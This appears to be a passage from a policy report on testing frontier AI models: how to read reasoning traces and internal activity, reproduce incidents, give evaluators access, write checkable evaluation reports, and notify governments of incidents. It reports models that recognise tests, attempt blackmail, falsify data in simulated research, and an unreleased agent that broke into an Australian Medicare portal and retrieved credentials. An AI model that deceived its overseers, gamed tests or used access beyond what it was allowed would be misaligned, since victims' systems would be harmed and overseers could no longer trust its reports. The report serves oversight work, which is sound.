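A model's internal signals and its written answers can also conflict. Heidari and colleagues studied six smaller open-weight models and found an internal signal in all of them that distinguished test questions from everyday conversations. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the strength of the signal did not reliably predict which answers did. Some of this mismatch may come from the measurement, because the signal might partly reflect the difference in style between test questions and everyday conversations.

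### What a regulator can conclude

Suppose a developer reports that its model attacked a forbidden target during a test. The written reasoning can support the claim that the model identified the target as forbidden and then attacked it, and anyone with the logs can check this. But the absence of a harmful plan in the written reasoning doesn't show that the model had none.

A model's internal activity can support a claim about the result of an experiment, for example that suppressing certain patterns led to blackmail attempts in 13 of 180 runs. Without an experiment, a list of words drawn from that activity is a reason to investigate further, but it shouldn't be the main support for a finding about why the model acted as it did.

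Signs of a problem in a model's reasoning or internal activity are much better evidence than the absence of signs. A regulator should take it seriously if the reasoning, the internal activity and the actions all point to deception. It should give much less weight to a developer's assurance that it found nothing in either the reasoning or the internal activity, particularly if the model can control what it writes.

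### When an incident won't repeat

An investigator who tries to reproduce an incident by giving the model the same inputs will often see it act differently, because a model's choice of words is usually partly random, and one different word early on can lead to a different series of actions.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. An investigator who repeated the task 100 times would have only about a 16 per cent chance of seeing this at least once, and would need about 1,760 runs for a 95 per cent chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, seven runs would be enough.

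The inputs may also be impossible to recover. A website may have changed, the developer may have updated the model, or another program may have sent the model a message that nobody kept. OpenAI had a similar problem when it reconstructed its staff's past programming tasks and used a language model to imitate the original tools' responses. A judge model that compared each reconstruction with the original mistook the reconstruction for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. That is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but a reconstruction can look convincing and still lack the detail that caused an incident.

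Failing to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Reproducing it shows that the model can act that way, but the original incident may have had a different cause.

Investigators can learn more by replaying the original record. If the developer has kept the exact version of the model and the full text, including the reasoning and the tools' responses, investigators can feed that text back through the model without generating a new answer. The model's internal activity should be nearly the same as it was during the incident, so they can apply methods like that of Gurnee and colleagues to the event itself. Replay is impossible if the developer has deleted the reasoning or retired the model without keeping a copy.

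## Choosing who tests and giving foreign testers access

Usually only the developer has the files investigators need to replay an incident. Outsiders need the developer's permission to open them, and its terms determine how much they can find out and publish.

### Four kinds of evaluator

| | Independence | Skill | Access | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Low, because a bad result costs their employer money | High, and they know the model best | Nearly everything | Whatever the company approves |
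| Hired evaluator | Limited, because the company chooses and pays them | Often deep in one field, such as biology | Whatever the contract covers | Often only with the company's approval |
| Embedded evaluator | Better if they take no payment, though the company still chooses them | High, and they get to know the company's systems | Close to an employee's, at best | Their own conclusions, minus redactions |
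| Government institute | Independent of the company but not of its own government | High at the best institutes, which can also use secret intelligence | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on the agreement and the government |

These differences suit the evaluators to different jobs. The developer's team can test a model throughout its training. A government institute is well placed to judge whether a hacking ability would matter to real attackers. An evaluator probably has to work inside a company to learn whether it acts on its monitoring alerts.

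External reviewers with access to a developer's internal information can reach different conclusions from the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but partly disagreed about the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed.

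An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the group accepts no payment for its risk assessments but does accept access to models and free tokens. Early in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the group's need for good relations with companies influenced the design of the exercise, including a "silent exit option" for participants.

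In 2025, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without needing their cooperation, because anyone could download the models' weights. But an evaluator working without the developer's involvement sees only the finished model, and learns nothing about how the company trained it or what safeguards it uses internally.

### What each level of access allows

| What the tester gets | What it can show | What it exposes |
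|---|---|---|
| The public product | What users can get past the current safeguards | Nothing new |
| An unreleased model with its safeguards | Whether the planned release resists misuse, while there is time to fix it | The new model's abilities and the launch plans |
| A version without safeguards | How much the model can do | A dangerous tool, if someone steals the tester's login |
| Reasoning records | Cheating, recognition of tests and any bad intentions the model writes down | Text that a competitor could use to train its own model |
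| Training checkpoints and internal activity | When a behaviour arose, and some of what the model doesn't write down | Training methods, and the weights if the tester holds a copy |
| Internal documents, logs and interviews | Whether the company follows its own rules | Trade secrets, private data and weaknesses in the company's security |

Testers who get a kind of access listed lower in the table still need the kinds listed above it. For example, they can't use a version without safeguards to check whether the safeguards work.

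Developers have given outsiders unreleased models for some time. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, OpenAI reported giving early checkpoints and launch candidates of its o3 model to outside testers, including the US and UK institutes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version is not enough, because a model can do serious harm inside the company developing it long before then. It adds that many risks also depend on the company's procedures, and that a model's good behaviour is hard to interpret if it recognises tests. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face breach, which it says arose too early in development for a final test to catch.

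Developers can reduce the risk of theft by letting testers use a model on the developer's servers instead of sending them the weights. The developer may then be able to see the tests, which is a problem for a government institute with secret attack scenarios. Testers also need to protect what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

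### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Agreeing on what evaluators could publish was harder. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

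Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

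Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, needs approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies these arrangements as a way to provide public accountability when some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. The company compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while a bank can't choose its examiners.

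OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff, but only as each assessment requires. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including anything the company's monitors missed. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire is studying models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a hired evaluator's.

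The fourth organisation, Apollo, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether training encouraged models to work covertly against the company, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a month, but the logs are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't publish the engineer's account. It can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how that limits its conclusions.

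Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, since each organisation has a set task and gets only the access OpenAI agrees it needs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development.

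A METR project at Anthropic, separate from the embedded arrangement, shows how much redactions can remove. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, after an 11-week investigation, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

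Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up their own AI development. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic redacted more than necessary. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust METR.

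The published finding about faster progress is weak evidence of METR's independence, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and rapid progress may appeal to investors. METR's disagreement about the warning threshold, published the same day, is better evidence.

### Washington and the British institute

In the autumn of 2026, it turned out that UK AISI might need the US government's consent as well as the developers' to test American models.

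*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Anthropic later limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and did not give it to UK AISI. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express) reports that UK AISI wrote in a letter published in September that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

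On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but the Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard calls the request a change of policy. British officials played down the effect and stressed that they were working closely with Washington. The British government argued in a statement that AI risks cross borders and no country can tackle them alone.

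The American reason has some merit. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, each additional tester adds to the risk that the model or its findings will leak before anyone fixes the flaws. But waiting for the US review could leave UK AISI with little time. If a developer finishes a model 35 days before launch and the US review takes 30 days, the maximum in President Trump's voluntary scheme, UK AISI would have five days. It estimated in 2024 that even its lightest round of tests would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. The US review could also be less thorough than the British one if CAISI, which has less funding, conducted it.

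On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Trump's spokespeople did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers talked to technology executives.

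NDTV Profit reports that Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear from his announcement whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

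OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. After the model solved the Zero Energy network, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and advised them to disconnect any system that didn't need the internet. UK AISI plans to test other companies' models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, but it will still need access to them.

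### Sharing tests between institutes

Countries without a frontier developer or an institute as large as Britain's depend mostly on what other institutes share. At the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, participants committed to share research, results of domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that institutes decide what is appropriate by asking whether the information belongs to a company, and whether it could help someone build a stronger model or cause harm if it leaked.

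By this test, institutes should share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an incident by default. They should decide case by case about detailed test methods and about results for models already on the market. By default, they should not share pre-release results or access to unreleased models with the network, though an institute might share them with a close ally. The proposal would protect developers' trust in the institutes, but most members would learn about a dangerous model only after its release.

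Joint testing is another way to share the work. Institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare the results, which also shows how much a score depends on how each institute tests. Britain and the United States had begun to set up joint testing by 2024.

An invented example shows how language and scoring can change a result. Two institutes send a model the same 100 harmful requests, one in English and the other in Swahili. The model gives 20 harmful answers in English and 30 in Swahili. Both institutes use the same AI judge, which detects 90 per cent of harmful answers in English but only 50 per cent in Swahili. They therefore count 18 harmful answers in English and 15 in Swahili, so the model looks slightly safer in Swahili although it is less safe in that language.

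People who know both languages would have to grade a sample of the answers to find the mistake. The institutes would also need the same settings, including the token limit. They could then vary one condition at a time to find what caused a difference.

In November 2026, Britain and Norway said they would explore sharing knowledge of the risks of advanced systems and of good practice in testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The parts on testing do not promise Norway access to unreleased models.

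### Accepting another country's test

Under *mutual recognition*, countries would accept each other's tests instead of repeating them. Developers would face fewer tests, and fewer institutes would have access to models without safeguards. Small countries would benefit from tests they couldn't afford to run.

For this to work, the institutes would have to agree on the tests, settings and scoring, and check each other's competence. One institute could rerun a random tenth of another's tasks and see whether any differences in the results were small enough to be due to chance. The accepting country would also need proof that the model on sale was the one the other institute had tested. The AI Security Institute lists later changes to a model that may require retesting, such as new tools, extra training for a particular field and the ability to handle longer texts. Recognition should therefore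 lapse after a major change.

Some tests would still have to be local. A British test in English might be weak evidence of how well a model's safeguards work in Swahili, and a test on one country's industrial controllers might miss a flaw in another's.

Secrecy could be harder to deal with. If country C in the water utility example had agreed to accept country B's tests, it would have been relying on a result it couldn't read. B's agreement with the developer would have to let B share at least its conclusion, the test conditions and the limits on what B had seen.

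## Writing an evaluation report that others can check

For country C to rely on country B's tests, its regulator needs an *evaluation report*, which states what the testers did, found and concluded. Developers often call the public version a system card.

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model shows how a score on its own can mislead. On a test about fixing failed virology experiments, o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the older o1, so it looked no more dangerous. But OpenAI had used an easy version of the test, in which the model picks one right answer from a list. The test's designers later asked both models to pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easy version may have hidden the difference because both models had reached its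 ceiling.

### What a reader needs

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological question set should state. They revised the list after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and they think it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields. A checklist for any dangerous capability test might look like this:

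| What the report states | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer may have tested an early version that was weaker than the one it released |
| Safeguards on or off, and any attempts to bypass them | With safeguards on, a low score may only show that the model refused |
| Number, format and source of the tasks, with a sample | A sample shows how hard the tasks are and how closely they resemble a real crime |
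| Who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed | A bad marking scheme can hide ability, and some AI graders favour models from their own family |
| Elicitation, including tools, prompts and token limits | A low score may reflect a lack of effort by the testers |
| Number of runs and margin of error | A difference between two scores may be due to chance |
| Baseline | A score of 60 per cent means little until the reader knows what experts or beginners score |
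| Threshold, and the date the developer set it | Otherwise the developer could choose the pass mark after seeing the score |
| Changes to the planned test | Dropping a few tasks can move a score across the threshold |
| Who tested, for how long and with what access | A tester can't find what the developer didn't let it see |
| Conclusion, what would have changed it, and the decision taken | The reader can check that the conclusion follows from the evidence and whether it affected the release |

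It is best to report results both with and without safeguards, because the difference can be surprising. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training that removed its refusals also made it less capable.

The threshold needs an explanation as well as a number. In one of their invented examples, a developer registers how it will interpret the scores with an outside body before testing. A score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model can't give expert laboratory advice. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it can, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory.

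A report that names an outside tester should also say which version of the model the tester examined and what conditions the company placed on publishing the findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that UK AISI tested an early snapshot of an Anthropic model in September 2025, and that outside testers could publish their findings after a company review and possible redaction.

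McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report how long the safety team had to consider the results before launch and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant. They want a forecast of how much tools and prompts could improve the model over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone will be able to download it. The standard covers only the reporting, so a developer can meet all of it with a badly designed test, but readers would be able to see that the test was bad.

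### What the EU and California require

The law requires some of this information. Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to send the AI Office a *Model Report* on each model that carries systemic risk. California's SB 53 (2025) requires a public transparency report for each new frontier model. It also requires large developers to provide confidential summaries about internal use.

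| | EU Model Report | California's transparency report | California's internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may read it | The AI Office, while the public gets a summary where necessary | Anyone | State officials with a specific need to know |
| When it is due | By launch, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | By launch | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
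| Test results | All relevant results, with methods, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, from large developers only | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Raw evidence | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | None | None |
| Outside testers | Their access and resources, the reason for choosing them, and their reports if confidentiality allows | The extent to which they took part | Not specified |

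The EU report is the most useful for checking a result. Its random samples are particularly valuable because they stop the developer from showing only the model's best behaviour. Five samples may be too few, though, because if a model cheated in 10 per cent of its runs, five random runs would include no cheating more often than not. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more.

The developer must also tell the AI Office about changes that affect how well safeguards work, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder to read. It must update the report when new evidence undermines its safety argument, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Each update lists what changed and why.

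The full report goes to one regulator, which has to protect confidential information in it. A ministry outside the EU may therefore see only the public summary.

California requires little detail in the public report. A developer below the revenue threshold has to give only basic facts, such as its website, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, and doesn't have to mention tests. A large developer must summarise its assessments, but the summary doesn't have to include the version tested, the elicitation, the number of runs, a baseline or a margin of error. It might be enough to give the result as "The model did not reach the threshold".

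California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. That should deter outright lies, but it may not deter a true statement that leaves out how close the model came.

Of the three documents, only the internal-use summaries are specifically about models used inside the company, but the law doesn't list what they must contain. The public can't obtain them through the state's public records law. The provision that lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government doesn't mention these summaries.

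### How good current reports are

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM list. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of their time. For most of the tests, two analysts separately judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. The three researchers then settled their differences and invited the companies to object.

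Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. At least one of the three reports fully satisfied eight of these and partly satisfied another eight. None satisfied the remaining seven. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would have changed the conclusion.

Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined total suggests. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models, which made its scores look like routine progress. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and roughly the same on the other three, although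 on one test the experts had taken a harder version.

All three researchers had also helped write STREAM, and they applied it to reports that came out before it. The low marks are therefore better evidence of what readers couldn't find out than of carelessness by the companies.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had published about dangerous capability tests of their flagship models. It described what they had published but gave no scores. Five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) described cyber tests. All but Meta also described biological or chemical tests and tests for deception or related misbehaviour. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described tests of automated AI research. The institute found no published tests in any of these four areas for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Those companies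 may have run tests privately, but a foreign regulator would have had no published results to check.

The two studies disagree about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute says Google published human and expert baselines for its biological and chemical tests, but Reed and colleagues found no human expert scores. Reed and colleagues checked every benchmark against a fixed rubric, so their finding is probably more reliable. The disagreement shows how hard it is to tell what a report contains when companies don't follow a common format.

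A complete report is still hard to use if the threshold is vague. Most thresholds come from companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent.

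Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

Any single score also depends on what its designers consider important. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) proposes a scorecard for model documentation that gives 25 per cent of the marks to safety evaluations, 20 per cent to critical risks and only 4 per cent to risk mitigations. A company could therefore score 96 per cent without reporting any risk mitigations.

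The American centre, when it was still called CAISI, published a first draft of guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, according to Executive Gov. In biology, SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, and adds rules of its own. It has published its own reports on some pre-release tests, including one on GPT-5.5. Readers can then compare the evaluator's account with the developer's, which they can't do where a contract lets the developer control publication.

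### What to leave out, and for whom

A biologist checking a test about making viruses would want to see every question, the model's best answers and the prompts that produced them. But publishing all of this would help attackers and leak the answers to later models.

Evaluators can often solve part of the problem by blacking out the dangerous words. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues remove the pathogen's name and the procedure from a question about enhancing a pathogen. Readers can still see that the question asks for genetic targets, laboratory steps and a way to verify the result. They can also see that a good answer included four steps in about 600 words, and that the question was of average difficulty. Readers can therefore judge what kind of test it was, but they can't check whether the answer was correct.

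Someone still has to check the answers, so it makes sense to write the report in three versions.

| | Readers | Contents | What readers can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Methods, scores, threshold, decision and a redacted sample | Whether the conclusion follows from the published evidence | Readers have to trust the developer about the rest |
| Regulator's version | Officials who supervise the developer | The same without commercial redactions, plus random transcripts and the types of equipment at risk | Whether the summary is fair and the safeguards are sufficient | Officials may lack the expertise, and secrecy rules may stop them from warning others |
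| Restricted technical annex | A few vetted specialists, perhaps at a government institute | Full questions and answers, working attacks and ways round the safeguards | Whether the grading was right and the test gives the same result again | A leak could be dangerous, and few people can find mistakes |

Regulators don't usually need the annex, just as country C needed the type of controller but not the details of the attack.

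A developer could abuse this arrangement by citing public safety to remove a paragraph that describes an embarrassing failure of its monitoring. Readers of the public summary couldn't distinguish this from a legitimate redaction.

California requires developers to describe and justify each redaction in a published report, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. A note such as "Removed: 600 words of laboratory steps, for public safety" gives a reader much more information than a black bar. But the rule doesn't require developers to show anyone the original, so it works mainly as a deterrent, and only if an investigator is likely to ask for the text. Developers that sign the EU Code give the AI Office the report with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The Code is stronger than California's rule for those developers,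 but an American developer could still have to withhold whatever US security law covers.

STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. The statement should make clear which passages the body read, whether those passages were dangerous, and whether they agree with the public conclusion. A statement such as "We have reviewed the evaluation" would be too vague to be useful.

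*Evaluation Cards* (2026) also suggests a cryptographic check. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing a single character produces a different code. A developer can publish the code for its test plan before testing and show the plan to a regulator later. If the regulator gets the same code from the file, the developer didn't rewrite the plan after seeing the results. The developer should add random text to the file before generating the code. Otherwise, if the plan said only "the threshold is 25 per cent", someone who guessed the wording could try every percentage until a code matched. The method doesn't show that the plan's contents are true.

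A company that leaves out a whole test is harder to catch than one that redacts a passage, because the report shows no sign of the omission. *Evaluation Cards* recommends that developers disclose whether they tested earlier versions without reporting the results, who received which results and when, and what they do about selective reporting. The surest check would be a confidential register, kept by an outsider, in which the developer enters each major test before running it. Anyone with access to the register could then see whether a test was missing from the report.

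### Telling governments before launch

Both the EU Model Report and California's public report can arrive as late as launch day. Suppose a company trains a model for six months, then spends two months testing it and adding safeguards. If the model crosses a warning threshold for hacking ability three months into training, a launch-day report will reach the authorities five months later. An early notice would give them time to get vulnerable software fixed and to ask how well the company protects the model's weights.

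Some existing rules already cover future development. The Code's signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. In the Model Report, they outline how they plan to develop the model it covers over the next six months. California's quarterly summaries may reveal a problem with an unreleased model, and the order that President Trump revoked had required reports on training plans. None of these provides a prompt warning that a particular model has crossed a threshold.

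Early reports have disadvantages. A half-trained model's abilities can change a lot, so some warnings will be wrong. If a report leaked, competitors could learn what a company is building, and thieves could learn when to try to steal it. A government might also want the dangerous ability for its own use and have little interest in telling anyone else.

A short notice would avoid some of these problems. Before a large training run, the developer could state when the run will start and end, how it protects the weights and when it will test the model. If a model crosses a warning line, the developer could add what the model did, how sure the testers are and who else needs to act. Neither notice needs to include the weights or a working attack. Under the Code, what companies submit about future developments is already subject to change, and the same rule would let a developer correct an early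 warning without a penalty for sending it. Early notice seems worth the risk for hacking ability, because defenders can use the extra months to fix flaws. The benefit is smaller for a harm that nobody can prepare for in that time.

### Rewriting one sentence

Return to the water utilities, and suppose that the developer in country A reports only that "the model did not reach the threshold" for attacks on pump controllers. A regulator in country C can do nothing with that sentence. Here is the same invented result as an entry in a version for foreign regulators:

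| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Final version of 3 March, which the developer will release unchanged on 28 March |
| Safeguards | Off during the test. The released version has filters, which an outside team needed nine hours to bypass |
| Tasks | 20 simulated water utilities, each with a different unpublished flaw. The model passes a task if it takes control of the pumps in any of ten attempts |
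| Elicitation | Standard hacking tools, six weeks of work on prompts and scaffolding, and 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Result | 5 of 20 tasks, or 25 per cent. With 5 million tokens per attempt, 3 of 20 |
| Uncertainty | 95 per cent interval from 9 to 49 per cent, if the 20 simulations are a fair sample of real utilities |
| Baseline | Six professional security testers passed 11 tasks on average, with two days per task |
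| Threshold | More than 25 per cent, which the developer registered with B's institute on 10 January |
| Changes to the plan | The developer planned 22 tasks but dropped two because the simulation sometimes crashed. The model had passed one of the two |
| Testers | The developer's staff. B's institute spent six days testing a February version, which passed 4 of the 20 tasks. The institute had no access to internal logs |
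| Decision | Release, with identity checks for customers who work on industrial controllers. The developer will test again by 30 June, or before any major change |
| Withheld | The names of three controller types and the steps of the attacks. B's institute holds both and will give the names to any water regulator that asks |

The original sentence was true, but the model was only just below the threshold. If the developer had kept the two dropped tasks, the model would have passed 6 of 22, or 27 per cent, and crossed the threshold. Ten times as many tokens raised the score from three tasks to five, so a larger budget might have raised it further.

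C's regulator would have good reason to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and to ask B's institute for the three names. It would still have to find out for itself which of its utilities use those controllers.

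## Detecting incidents and misuse in time

Knowing the names of three controller types would help country C's utilities prepare for an attack, but they would also need to hear quickly if a model got into one of their systems. In 2026, organisations whose systems had been entered by a model often waited months to hear about it. Most of the known cases happened during developers' own tests, so the victims had no reason to expect an intrusion.

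### The stages of delay

Four delays come between an incident and its report. Somebody has to notice that something went wrong (*detection*) and work out which system caused it and who was affected (*attribution*). The developer then has to decide whether to tell anyone and, if so, send the notice.

| Stage | Common cause of delay | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | Nobody reads the logs of a test that seemed to go normally | Alerts that stop an agent as soon as it leaves its permitted area |
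| Detection to attribution | The victim sees an intruder but can't tell whose it is | Time-stamped logs, a list of every running test, and an address where victims can ask |
| Attribution to decision | Staff have no rule for what is serious enough to report | Severity levels written in advance, and a named person with a deadline |
| Decision to notice | Nobody knows whom to contact, or the company waits for a complete account | A tested list of contacts, and a first notice with partial findings |

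The stages can overlap. A developer that knows its model entered a hospital's network can warn the hospital the same day and work out later how the model got in.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model was answering research questions in an internal test, including one about public spending on medicines for skin conditions, when it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's statement, which says that the model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached patient records, but did find activity involving the websites of three other Australian agencies.

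OpenAI discovered all this while reviewing earlier training and test runs. It began the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 11 August, 54 days after it happened. The review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

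OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian parliament that the company had been trying to come up with a standard for when to notify, and that he thought a law could supply one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and didn't mention the breach. Kwon said Altman didn't know about it, although others in the company did.

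The first notice was inaccurate despite the extra month. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's 28 September statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Victims need to know this quickly so they can change stolen passwords. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). A provisional notice in August, corrected later, would have been more useful than a late one that also needed correcting.

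OpenAI sent the email to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. It arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first looked at it about 35 hours later. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the staff treated it as a possible flaw, which they confirmed on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI safety institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A notice therefore needs a fifth stage, in which it reaches somebody with the authority to act.

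TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the total delay before notification at 84 days. That figure seems to be based on the American date of the breach and the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days. The prime minister's office heard about 92 days after the breach.

Australia's systems had missed the intrusion too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

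### Who noticed first

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew | Who noticed first | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
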